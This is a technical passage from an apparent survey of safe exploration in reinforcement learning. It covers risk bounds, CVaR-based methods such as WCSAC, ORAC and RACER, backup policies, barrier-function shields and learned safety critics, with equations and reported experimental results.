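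From these beliefs the agent calculates the risk of an action, meaning the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next $m$ steps if it takes that action and then the safest ones available. It works out both an expected risk $\bar\rho$ and an approximate variance $V$, which shows how far its estimate might be off. It admits an action only if

$$\bar\rho(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{1-C}\,V(s,a)} \;\le\; \Phi_{\max},$$

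where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable risk and $C$ is the confidence required. The left side comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the given mean and variance. The agent then applies the Boltzmann rule to the admitted actions. If it can admit none, it takes the action with the lowest expected risk, even when that risk is above the limit.

Suppose an agent looks one step ahead, starts with counts of 1 for both a safe and an unsafe outcome, and has tried an action 20 times without harm. The expected risk is 4.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. At 90 percent confidence ($C = 0.9$), the left side of the test is 17.6 percent, so the agent rejects the action under a 10 percent limit. The action would need 38 harmless tries to pass. Mitta and colleagues lower $C$ each time the agent visits the state so that it can make more of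 those tries. At $C = 0.5$, the left side falls to 8.9 percent, so 20 tries are enough.

They tested the method on another slippery 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped in a random direction on 4 percent of moves. The agent could see unsafe states up to two steps away. The figures below are averages over ten runs for an agent with five actions. The weak prior gave the intended move a count of 12, and the accurate prior gave it 96. Both gave each alternative a count of 1.

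| Prior belief | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a penalty, no risk test | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 66.0 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 10.8 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 27.9 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 6.4 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.1 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 2.9 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 0.2 |

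A stricter risk limit made the uninformed agent fail more often. When the agent first saw an unsafe state, it judged every action too risky and picked one more or less at random. If that action caused no harm, the agent then rated it the safest and repeated it on every later visit. In one run, the agent chose to stay where it was and kept doing so until it slipped.

At a 1 percent limit, the accurate prior led to more failures than the weak one. The weak prior put the chance of slipping towards a particular neighbouring square at 6.25 percent when it was really 1 percent, so the agent avoided squares beside the danger. The agent with the accurate prior correctly judged that these squares met the limit and walked through them. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so the small risks added up to failures in 2.9 percent of episodes. A designer who wants a 1 percent limit per episode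 has to set a much lower limit per decision.

The method assumes a finite set of states, the ability to recognise nearby unsafe ones, and a prior that is not badly wrong. It reduces violations but does not prevent them. It also became less dependable when the agent had more actions to choose from. With diagonal moves added, the agent with the weak prior and the 1 percent limit crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and failed 14.5 times. On a small Pacman game with a 33 percent limit, an agent that looked two steps ahead reached a 75 percent success rate after 77 failures, and one that looked three steps ahead reached it after 68, each in a single run. Ordinary Q-learning lost all 1,500 games.

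### Limiting the worst costs

Tables of counts are impractical for robots with continuous states and actions. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, instead adapted soft actor-critic, a widely used deep learning algorithm that explores by rewarding the policy for keeping its actions varied. Their Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) adds a safety critic that predicts the mean $Q_C$ and variance $V_C$ of future cost. It assumes that cost follows a bell curve, which gives a simple formula for CVaR:

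$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx Q_C(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. For the worst tenth of cases, the multiplier on the standard deviation is about 1.75; for the worst half it is 0.8. With a mean cost of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a budget of 15, a policy would break the limit on the worst tenth, at 18.8, but meet the limit on the worst half, at 14. The actor maximises reward minus a multiple $\lambda$ of this tail cost, and $\lambda$ rises whenever the tail cost exceeds the budget.

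Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas, with a cost budget of 15. These are the results of 300 test runs after training:

| Limit during training | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Expected cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst 90 percent | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
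| Worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on expected cost stayed within that limit, but its worst runs were worse than the worst runs of an agent with no limit. Nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its runs. A cost distribution with many harmless runs and a few terrible ones is far from Gaussian, so the Gaussian safety critic can misestimate the tail. A 2022 version of the method learns the quantiles of the cost distribution instead.

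These figures are for policies after training. The agents still entered hazards during training, though the more cautious versions did so less often. The method assumes only that the agent receives a cost signal, and the agent has to incur costs to learn from that signal.

### The case for exploring optimistically

An agent can have a cautious goal without exploring cautiously. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent designed to find the policy with the best CVaR of return from as little experience as possible. The agent assumes that actions it has rarely tried are better than its data suggest, an approach known as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

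Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the whole distribution of returns for each action. If $F(x)$ is the estimated probability of a return of at most $x$, and the agent has tried the action $n$ times, it replaces $F$ with

$$\tilde F(x) = \max\Big(F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},\, 0\Big)$$

for every $x$ below the highest possible return. In effect, the agent takes a share $c/\sqrt n$ of the probability from the worst outcomes and moves it to the best possible one. Suppose that returns can range from 0 to 100, and an action has returned 0 in a tenth of tries and 50 in the rest. The average of its worst quarter is 30. With $c = 1$, an agent that has tried it 25 times ignores the worst fifth of the distribution and values the action at 50. After 400 tries the value falls to 40, and after 10,000 to 32.

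Keramati and colleagues prove that a large enough $c$ makes the estimate at least as high as the true CVaR with high probability. The proof covers the evaluation of a fixed policy from a fixed set of data, and it can require a large $c$. For a problem with 25 states and 95 percent confidence, $c$ is about 21, so an action's data would have no effect on its value until the agent had tried it more than 440 times. They chose $c$ by trial in their experiments.

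The optimistic agent learned faster than an epsilon-greedy agent with the same cautious goal on simulated machine replacement, HIV treatment and insulin dosing. For the insulin task, Keramati and colleagues tuned both methods on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. Blood sugar became dangerously high or low in 11.2, 2.3 and 3.3 percent of the three patients' training episodes with the epsilon-greedy agent, and in 4.2, 1.4 and 1.7 percent with the optimistic one. The optimistic agent had fewer of these episodes because it found a good policy sooner. Its algorithm does nothing to avoid harm during learning, and Keramati and colleagues recommend it only where bad outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

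### Optimism under a cost budget

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues apply the same idea to WCSAC, with separate reward and cost, in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They argue that WCSAC's caution can leave it with too little experience of the safest route. Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains the task policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a different, more exploratory policy.

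ORAC trains several critics from different starting points and treats their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It adds a multiple of this disagreement to the predicted reward, giving a high estimate $\hat Q_R$, and subtracts a multiple of it from each quantile of the predicted cost before computing CVaR, giving a low estimate $\hat Q_C$. The learned multiplier $\lambda$ then becomes

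$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C(s,a))\big),$$

so cost counts for less when the optimistic estimate is under the budget $d$ and for more when it is over. With $\lambda = 2$ and a budget of 10, the weight is 4 at an optimistic cost of 12, 0.5 at a cost of 8.5, and zero at 8 or less.

The task policy draws each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_T$ and variance $\Sigma_T$. For exploration, ORAC moves the mean to

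$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\,g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma_T\,g}}, \qquad g = \nabla_a\big[\hat Q_R(s,a) - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C(s,a)\big]_{a=\mu_T}.$$

The gradient $g$ gives the change of action that would most improve the optimistic balance of reward and cost, and the shift is always $\delta$ standard deviations long. In the experiments, $\delta$ started at 4 and fell steadily to zero, so early exploratory actions were far from those the task policy would normally choose.

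The clearest evidence comes from a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always costs 4. With a budget of 5 and a guard in 15 percent of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which is within the budget, but 20 in the worst 5 percent of cases. An agent that limits expected cost should therefore take the short route, and one that limits cost in the worst cases should take the long one.

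In ten runs, WCSAC found the long route six times and ORAC found it every time. With a guard in only 10 percent of episodes, WCSAC found it three times and ORAC eight times. In the failed runs that McCarthy and colleagues describe, WCSAC took neither route and never reached the goal. They suspect that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never gathered the data to correct the estimate. Optimism alone may not have been enough, because they had also placed a small reward along the long route after early agents explored it too little.

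The advantage was modest on larger tasks. PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are simulated robot tasks with obstacles, and CityLearn simulates heating and cooling a building through random power cuts. McCarthy and colleagues changed how both methods compute CVaR for these tasks because the quantile version of WCSAC had exceeded its budget.

| Task and budget | Tail limited | WCSAC: reward, tail cost | ORAC: reward, tail cost |
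|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | worst half | 33.8, 8.7 | 34.2, 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 10 | worst quarter | 32.1, 10.6 | 32.8, 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 10 | worst half | 14.2, 11.9 | 13.9, 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 10 | worst quarter | 10.1, 11.4 | 11.2, 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 720 | worst 5 percent | −1,418, 700 | −1,299, 703 |

Every difference on the two robot tasks is smaller than the spread between runs. In CityLearn, ORAC earned more reward at almost the same tail cost and broke the temperature limit less often during power cuts.

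ORAC assumes that disagreement between critics is a fair measure of ignorance. This assumption is a weak point because the optimistic cost estimate falls furthest below the average prediction where the critics disagree most. The agent may therefore give cost no weight when it tries an unfamiliar action that is dangerous. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a policy that is safe once training ends.

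### Seeking the upper part of the return distribution

Risk-seeking exploration goes further and has the agent favour actions whose best outcomes are good. For example, the agent might rank actions by the average of the best quarter of their predicted returns. Suppose one action always returns 10, and another returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise. The second has a mean of 6.4, but its best quarter averages 12, so the agent prefers it regardless of the size of the loss.

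Choosing actions with a wide spread of predicted returns makes sense when the spread comes from ignorance, because trying those actions narrows it. Keramati and colleagues cite Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, who used the return distribution this way in deterministic environments in 2018. If the environment is random, the spread never disappears, and the agent may keep choosing a risky action whose returns it already understands. Mavrin and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by separating the two sources of uncertainty. Their exploration bonus uses the spread above the median and fades during training.

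Both methods are designed to achieve high expected return and have no safety limit. They are therefore better suited to video games, where the agent can survive its mistakes, than to controlling a turbine, where a mistake could damage the machine.

### Fewer crashes in off-road driving

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) contradicted ORAC's finding on whether caution impedes learning, in an experiment with a real vehicle. It trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. Crashes and rollovers could damage the car, and somebody had to put it back on the course after each one.

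RACER also trains several critics, but disagreement among them makes it more cautious. It pools their predicted return distributions and chooses actions by the CVaR of the result, so one critic that predicts a possible crash can be enough to make the agent avoid an action. Suppose four critics predict a certain return of 100, while a fifth predicts an even chance of 100 or a crash worth 0. The pooled distribution has a 10 percent chance of a crash, so its CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes is 0. Averaging the five critics' separate CVaRs would give 80.

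The car also starts with a low speed limit, which the algorithm raises when the critics' CVaR favours going faster. To prevent overconfidence about untried speeds, training pushes the critics towards uncertain predictions for actions beyond the limit.

On the real course, RACER had two failures during training and an earlier soft actor-critic system had four. Above 2 metres per second the counts were zero and two. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 against 2.92 metres per second. These numbers are too small to establish much by themselves, but simulation gave a similar picture over five runs of 250,000 steps each:

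| Method | Failures on flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Failures on bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Soft actor-critic with a failure limit | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

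WCSAC, which models only aleatoric uncertainty, was slow and still crashed often. On a simulated running task, it failed only 14 times but barely moved, the kind of paralysis that worries ORAC's designers. RACER failed 11 times on the same task and reached a speed of 9.61. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fewer crashes helped the car learn because its networks spent less capacity on fitting rare, extreme events. Extreme caution did slow RACER down, and its performance dropped sharply when it considered only the worst 5 percent of outcomes or less.

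The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in what a cautious agent can learn. Slow driving is fairly safe and also teaches the car something about driving slightly faster, so RACER could increase its speed gradually. In the maze, staying away from both routes teaches the agent nothing about how bad the long one is. Optimism is useful there if mistakes are tolerable. RACER requires the designer to know a cautious range of actions to start from, and Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that some tasks have none. They aimed to reduce failures enough to get a fast policy, and they say that a full-sized autonomous car would need a true safety constraint.

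## Backup policies and the gradual widening of exploration

RACER's car could start slowly because slow driving is fairly harmless. With a gas turbine, however, an action can look harmless when the agent takes it and still make damage unavoidable a few steps later. Before trying something new, the agent therefore has to judge whether it could still get back to safety. Hans and colleagues built their 2008 turbine method around this judgement. It combines a backup policy for returning to safety, a safety function that predicts how bad conditions would get on the way back, and a scheme for exploring outwards from the starting state.

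### States with no way back

Besides fatal transitions, whose reward falls below a threshold $\tau$, they distinguish three kinds of state:

- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action there is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

Later papers call a state feasible if some policy can avoid violations forever from there, so supercritical states are infeasible. The agent may pass through critical states if it then acts correctly, but it must never enter a supercritical one.

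Their simulated turbine shows why the present reward is a poor guide. The fuel setting $f$ runs from 0 to 1, and each action lowers it by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. The new fuel setting determines the humming $h$ and the reward:

$$h_{t+1} = \max\Big(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\Big), \qquad r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \Big(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\Big)^2 .$$

Humming grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below. But at 0.5 or less the reward cannot exceed 1, while the best policy averages 1.166. A good policy therefore has to spend some time with the fuel above 0.5, where the humming grows. The fatal threshold is −1.

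At fuel 0.7 and humming 5, the reward is about +1.0, comfortably above the threshold. Suppose the agent now cuts the fuel at every step, and compare this with the same policy starting from humming 4:

| Step | Fuel | Humming, from 5 | Reward | Humming, from 4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 5.00 | +1.02 | 4.00 | +1.36 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 6.50 | +0.07 | 5.20 | +0.66 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 7.80 | −0.92 | 6.24 | −0.06 |
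| 3 | 0.55 | 8.58 | −1.66 | 6.86 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 8.58 | −1.88 | 6.86 | −0.83 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 7.72 | −1.52 | 6.18 | −0.67 |

When the turbine starts at humming 5, the third step is fatal. Every other sequence of actions also crosses the threshold within three steps, so the state is supercritical. When it starts at humming 4, the turbine recovers, with a lowest reward of −0.83, so that state is only critical. But if the agent keeps the fuel at 0.7 for even one step, it earns a reward of 0.77 and the humming rises to 5.6, from which the turbine cannot recover.

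### Predicting the lowest reward to come

The safety function estimates $R^\pi_{\min}(s,a)$, the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and followed the backup policy $\pi$ from then on. The agent explores an action only if this estimate is above the threshold.

Hans and colleagues' hand-written backup policy cuts the fuel when it is above 0.4 and raises it otherwise. At fuel 0.7 and humming 4, the true values under this policy are −0.83 for cutting the fuel, −2.62 for keeping it unchanged and −7.20 for raising it, so only cutting it passes.

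The agent doesn't have the equations, so it has to learn such values from its own exploration. It records the lowest reward that followed each action and fits a quadratic surface to nearby samples. This step is delicate because, as long as exploration has been safe, no recorded reward lies below −1, and the agent has to recognise fatal actions by extrapolating from harmless ones. Later methods use neural safety critics for this prediction, and many of these critics learn from recorded failures instead.

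An existing plant often has a controller that can serve as the backup policy. If that controller is not safe, Hans and colleagues propose learning a backup policy from recorded transitions. Ordinary reinforcement learning would be the wrong tool, because a policy with the highest total reward may accept a fatal transition on the way. They change the Bellman equation, the rule that relates an action's value to the values of the next state, so that the policy maximises the lowest reward to come:

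$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'}\, \min\Big[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$. The outer minimum assumes the worst possible next state. The inner minimum takes the lower of the immediate reward and the lowest reward that would follow under the best later actions. Heger's worst-case rule also assumes the worst next state, but it sums rewards along the way, so a large gain can offset a fatal step, which is impossible in this equation. Reachability values, which later offline methods use to avoid every violation, have much the same form.

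Any constant below all the rewards also solves the equation, so Hans and colleagues require a non-trivial solution, which they compute by dynamic programming.

### Exploring level by level

Although these two parts would in principle let the agent explore anywhere, Hans and colleagues thought it more prudent to widen the explored area gradually. The starting state has level 0. When an exploratory action leads from a state of level $l$ to a new state, the new state gets level $l+1$. A new state reached under the backup policy gets the same level as the state before it. The agent tries every action that the safety function allows in all states of one level before it moves on to the next.

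To widen exploration gradually, the agent returns to old states that still have untried actions. In a small deterministic problem, it can store its transitions as a graph and search for a path. For larger or random problems, Hans and colleagues cluster similar states and have the agent learn the route by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

They ran two experiments on the turbine. One combined the hand-written backup policy with graph search, and the other combined a backup policy learned from 324 transitions of a teacher's operation with the clustered version. Neither exploration caused a fatal transition. They then used two methods to compute final policies from the data that each had gathered. The table gives the average rewards of these policies:

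| Backup policy during exploration | Final policy from dynamic programming | Final policy from neural fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 1.164 | 1.166 |
| Learned from the teacher | 1.132 | 1.166 |

Neural fitted Q-iteration, which learns action values from a fixed set of transitions, matched the optimum of 1.166 in both experiments, although the second agent had explored a smaller area. Hans and colleagues attribute the smaller area to the short teacher recording. The learned backup policy recovered less well, so the predicted lowest rewards were lower and the agent rejected actions sooner than necessary. The two experiments also differ in their route planning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backup policy.

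The turbine has two state variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left open how to handle many variables, how well the clustered version works with randomness, and how to estimate the safety function's errors. The last question matters most because a single optimistic error can be fatal.

### Small noise around a safe baseline

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, do without a prediction of danger. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, treats unfamiliarity as the risk. It keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimated value, and defines the risk of a state $s$ as

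$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the nearest stored state is closer than } \theta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The distance $\theta$ is set to the average distance between successive states when a baseline controller runs the system. The baseline has to be safe but may be far from optimal.

In the first stage, the agent learns to copy the baseline. Recording everything the baseline did was not enough on a simulated helicopter. The recordings from 100 episodes contained 600,000 cases, but the copy still crashed continuously because small copying errors added up and carried it into states with no close match among those cases. PI-SRL therefore lets the agent fly from the start. The agent repeats the stored action when it knows the state; otherwise, the baseline takes over and the agent stores what the baseline did. After enough episodes, the agent rarely needs the baseline.

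In the second stage, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored actions, and the baseline still takes over in unknown states. The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward comes within 5 percent of the best so far. It replaces a stored action if the noisy version did better than expected, and it adds the unknown states from those episodes to its memory, so the known region grows or moves.

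The helicopter has to hover near a fixed point in wind. Its state has 12 dimensions and its action has 4, and it crashes if, for example, it drifts more than 20 metres away or tilts more than 30 degrees from its target orientation. The copied policy averaged a reward of about −85,000 per episode. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the agent did not crash in 5,000 episodes and averaged about −36,000. With $\sigma = 0.009$, it reached about −15,000, close to the best known policies, but crashed a small number of times. An evolutionary method that had won a 2009 competition on this task did slightly better, at about −14,000, but crashed considerably more often. Raising $\sigma$ further caused more crashes without increasing the reward.

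García and Fernández accept this trade-off openly. The user sets the risk through $\sigma$, and only $\sigma = 0$ eliminates exploration risk, but then the agent learns almost nothing new. Even $\sigma = 0$ is safe only while conditions stay the same. In a simulated car-parking task, they tripled the steering noise after the first stage, and the car kept hitting the wall with $\sigma = 0$.

The risk function is weak because distance from familiar states is a poor indicator of distance from danger. In the parking task, the best path ran close to an obstacle, and the setting with the highest reward caused about 79 collisions in 500 trials. García and Fernández acknowledge that failures are unavoidable where the known region borders the error states. PI-SRL also calls the baseline only after the agent has reached an unknown state, which can be too late. In the turbine example, an agent that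 knew the turbine up to humming 4 and then kept the fuel at 0.7 would hand over control at 5.6, when no controller could help. The noise must therefore be small enough that the first unfamiliar state is still recoverable, but the agent cannot check this.

### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Both methods require considerable prior knowledge. Hans and colleagues require that a safe policy exists and that exploration starts in a safe state. Their agent also needs a backup policy or records to learn one from, and its safety function must predict correctly for untried actions. García and Fernández also need a safe baseline, and they assume that similar actions are appropriate in nearby states and have similar effects there.

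Could a cleverer algorithm do without all this? A small example shows that it could not. Suppose a machine has two buttons. One destroys it and the other is harmless, and the agent has no information about which is which. Its first press comes before any feedback, so it presses the left button with some probability $p$ that is the same in both possible worlds. If the left button is the fatal one, the agent destroys the machine with probability $p$; if the right one is, with probability $1-p$. Since

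$$\max(p,\,1-p) \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

no algorithm can promise a failure probability below 50 percent in both worlds, let alone zero. A third button that does nothing helps only if the agent already knows that it does nothing.

Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, states that, in general, nobody can ensure safety during training without prior knowledge. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) presents an algorithm that does not assume a known safe action for each state, so it is designed to shrink violations towards zero as the estimates improve rather than to prevent them entirely.

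In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) report zero violations during training with no prior model of the dynamics and no offline data, on simple tasks where earlier methods incurred hundreds of violations before reaching decent rewards. Their method still relies on prior knowledge, in the form of a starting policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. Their safety argument also assumes that the agent's learned model estimates its own uncertainty correctly.

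A safe starting policy is not enough for learning, however. An agent told that the right button is harmless can press it forever without an accident, but it will never find out whether the left button is better unless something else it knows connects the two. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* makes this connection by assuming that safety varies smoothly between neighbouring states, so measurements in a known safe area can justify a step just beyond it. The method was designed for problems such as a rover exploring unmapped ground, and it also requires that the rover can get back. That requirement follows *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), which defined safety as the ability to return. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that standard exploration guarantees assume every state can be reached from every other, whereas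 most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much.

Gradual widening cannot reach a better policy on the far side of an unsafe region, because no sequence of small safe steps leads there. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) therefore excludes such disconnected policies from those its agent can be expected to find.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents whose performance eventually approaches the best possible in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything to be sure of missing nothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event, including the agent's destruction, will then either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way to earn nearly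 maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. As an alternative, they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and consults the mentor less and less as the expected information gain falls. In the limit, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, but it is not guaranteed to do as well as possible.

### Simulating the return trip

A sufficiently good model removes the need to extrapolate the safety function, because the agent can compute the return trip before each action. Backup control barrier functions do this. The designer first certifies a small base set, a region around a resting point in which a simple controller can hold the system for ever. From the current state $x$, the method then simulates the backup policy for a fixed time $T$ and computes

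$$h_T(x) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0\le t\le T} h_{\text{safe}}\big(\phi_b(x,t)\big),\ h_{\text{base}}\big(\phi_b(x,T)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi_b(x,t)$ is the state that the backup policy would reach after time $t$. The functions $h_{\text{safe}}$ and $h_{\text{base}}$ are zero or positive inside the safe set and the base set and negative outside. If $h_T(x) \ge 0$, the backup policy can bring the system home without a violation and keep it there. This is Hans and colleagues' lowest reward to come in another form, with a safety margin in place of the reward and known equations in place of a fitted surface.

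A shield, that is, a check at run time that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, then looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the task policy proposes, subject to

$$\frac{d}{dt}h_T(x) + \alpha\, h_T(x) \ge 0 .$$

The margin may shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha$ times its current value. For instance, with $\alpha = 1$ per second, a margin of 0.2 may shrink by at most 0.2 per second, and a margin of zero must not shrink at all.

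The shield is still only as permissive as its backup policy. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the agent learn an additional backup policy while it explores. Their method, RLBUS, starts from several hand-made backup policies, each with its own base set, and adds a neural network policy that switches to the hand-made ones when the system nears their base sets. A state counts as safe if at least one backup policy would return the system from there to a base set. An untrained network may add no safe states, but the hand-made policies keep their guarantee. As the network improves, the permitted region grows. The network trains on the return trajectories that the shield already simulates, and its reward is the lowest margin along each trajectory.

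Rabiee and Safari prove that the system never leaves the safe set during training if it starts in the certified region. They tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with a limited motor, where the task reward was highest at an angle that the two hand-made policies could not certify. An ordinary soft actor-critic agent violated the limits several times. With the shield, the agent never violated them, whether or not it learned a backup policy. It received more reward when it did learn one, because after 100 episodes the permitted region had grown to include the best angle.

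The proof requires exact knowledge of how the system moves, and a pendulum has only two state variables. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach to a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They train the backup policy first. Its value is $\beta^N$ (where $\beta$ is below 1) if it reaches the base set safely in $N$ steps and 0 if it fails, so it learns to get there quickly. They then freeze it and train the task policy with the shield as its last layer.

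The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling that it was not allowed to cross. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Episodes without violation | Typical position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| Soft actor-critic, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 |
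| Soft actor-critic, limit on expected cost | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| Shield with hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 |
| Shield with learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 |

The learned backup policy could recover from 84 percent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69 and 36 percent, and this difference accounts for most of the gain in tracking. The task policy was still unsafe on its own, and every episode ended in a violation when Yun and colleagues removed the shield after training.

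Simulating a longer return trip would also enlarge the permitted region, but it takes more computation at every decision. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, avoid this extra computation by storing return trips that the method has already certified. They cover each trip with a chain of small balls in the state space, and the backup policy carries the system from each ball to the next and finally into the base set. A new simulation then only has to reach one of the stored balls. The certified region grows outwards during operation, like the levels of 2008, but with a proof for each addition. In their quadrotor simulation, the method completed the task with a shorter prediction than the standard method needed.

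These experiments did not demonstrate the guarantees of any of the three barrier methods on real hardware, and a perfect safety record in a simulator that matches the model exactly mainly confirms the mathematics. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work. Without an exact model, the backup policy has to rely on a learned model with cautious cost estimates, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), or on records of past failures.

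## Safety critics and recovery policies learned from recorded failures

The turbine agent of Hans and colleagues had no recorded failures to learn from. Failures are easier to predict when the log contains examples of them. Someone may have caused these deliberately, under supervision, or they may have happened while the robot was practising another task. The robot can then learn which actions lead to failure before it starts a new task.

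### The safety critic and its equation

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of failure after an action. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at time $t$ violates a safety limit and 0 if it does not, and let the run end at the first violation. For an agent that follows policy $\pi$, the critic should satisfy

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

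A state that is a violation has a risk of 1, regardless of what happens afterward. In any other state, the risk is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, this is the probability of ever failing, the same quantity as Geibel and Wysotzki's $\rho$. A discount factor below 1 gives distant failures less weight.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a neural network to satisfy this equation. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network and moves the current estimate towards the result. A recorded crash first raises the estimate for the action just before it, and repeated passes through the data then raise the estimates for earlier actions. The critic learns without rewards, so the log can come from a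 different task.

### Two policies and a switch

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use the critic to decide which of two policies controls the robot. They argue that it is hard to train a single policy to pursue reward and avoid violations at once. They therefore train a task policy only to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to minimize risk.

The researchers caused failures on purpose to create their logs. For navigation tasks, they placed a simulated robot at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For Object Extraction, a task in which a gripper must pick out a red block without toppling any blocks, they steered the gripper towards the red block and added noise to its movements once it was close. The Object Extraction log had 20,000 transitions, 363 of them with violations.

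The algorithm first trains the critic and the recovery policy on the log. The recovery policy comes in two versions. One is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest predicted risk. The other is a planner that uses a learned model of the robot's motion to search for a low-risk sequence of actions. Online training then repeats four steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic's estimate for this action is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot executes it. Otherwise the robot executes the recovery policy's action.
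3. The algorithm stores the outcome twice. The critic and the recovery policy get a record with the action that the robot executed. The task policy gets a record with the action that it proposed, even if the robot did something else.
4. The critic and both policies learn from their new records.

The task policy needs the relabelling in the third step to learn about its own proposals. Suppose it proposes driving towards a wall, and the recovery policy backs away instead. If the record contained the action actually taken, the task policy would learn only what backing away achieves, and might keep proposing to drive at the wall. With the relabelled record, it learns that driving forward here ends in a retreat without progress. In effect, it trains in a modified environment where dangerous actions lead back to safety. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the relabelling on Object Extraction,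 the robot rarely succeeded.

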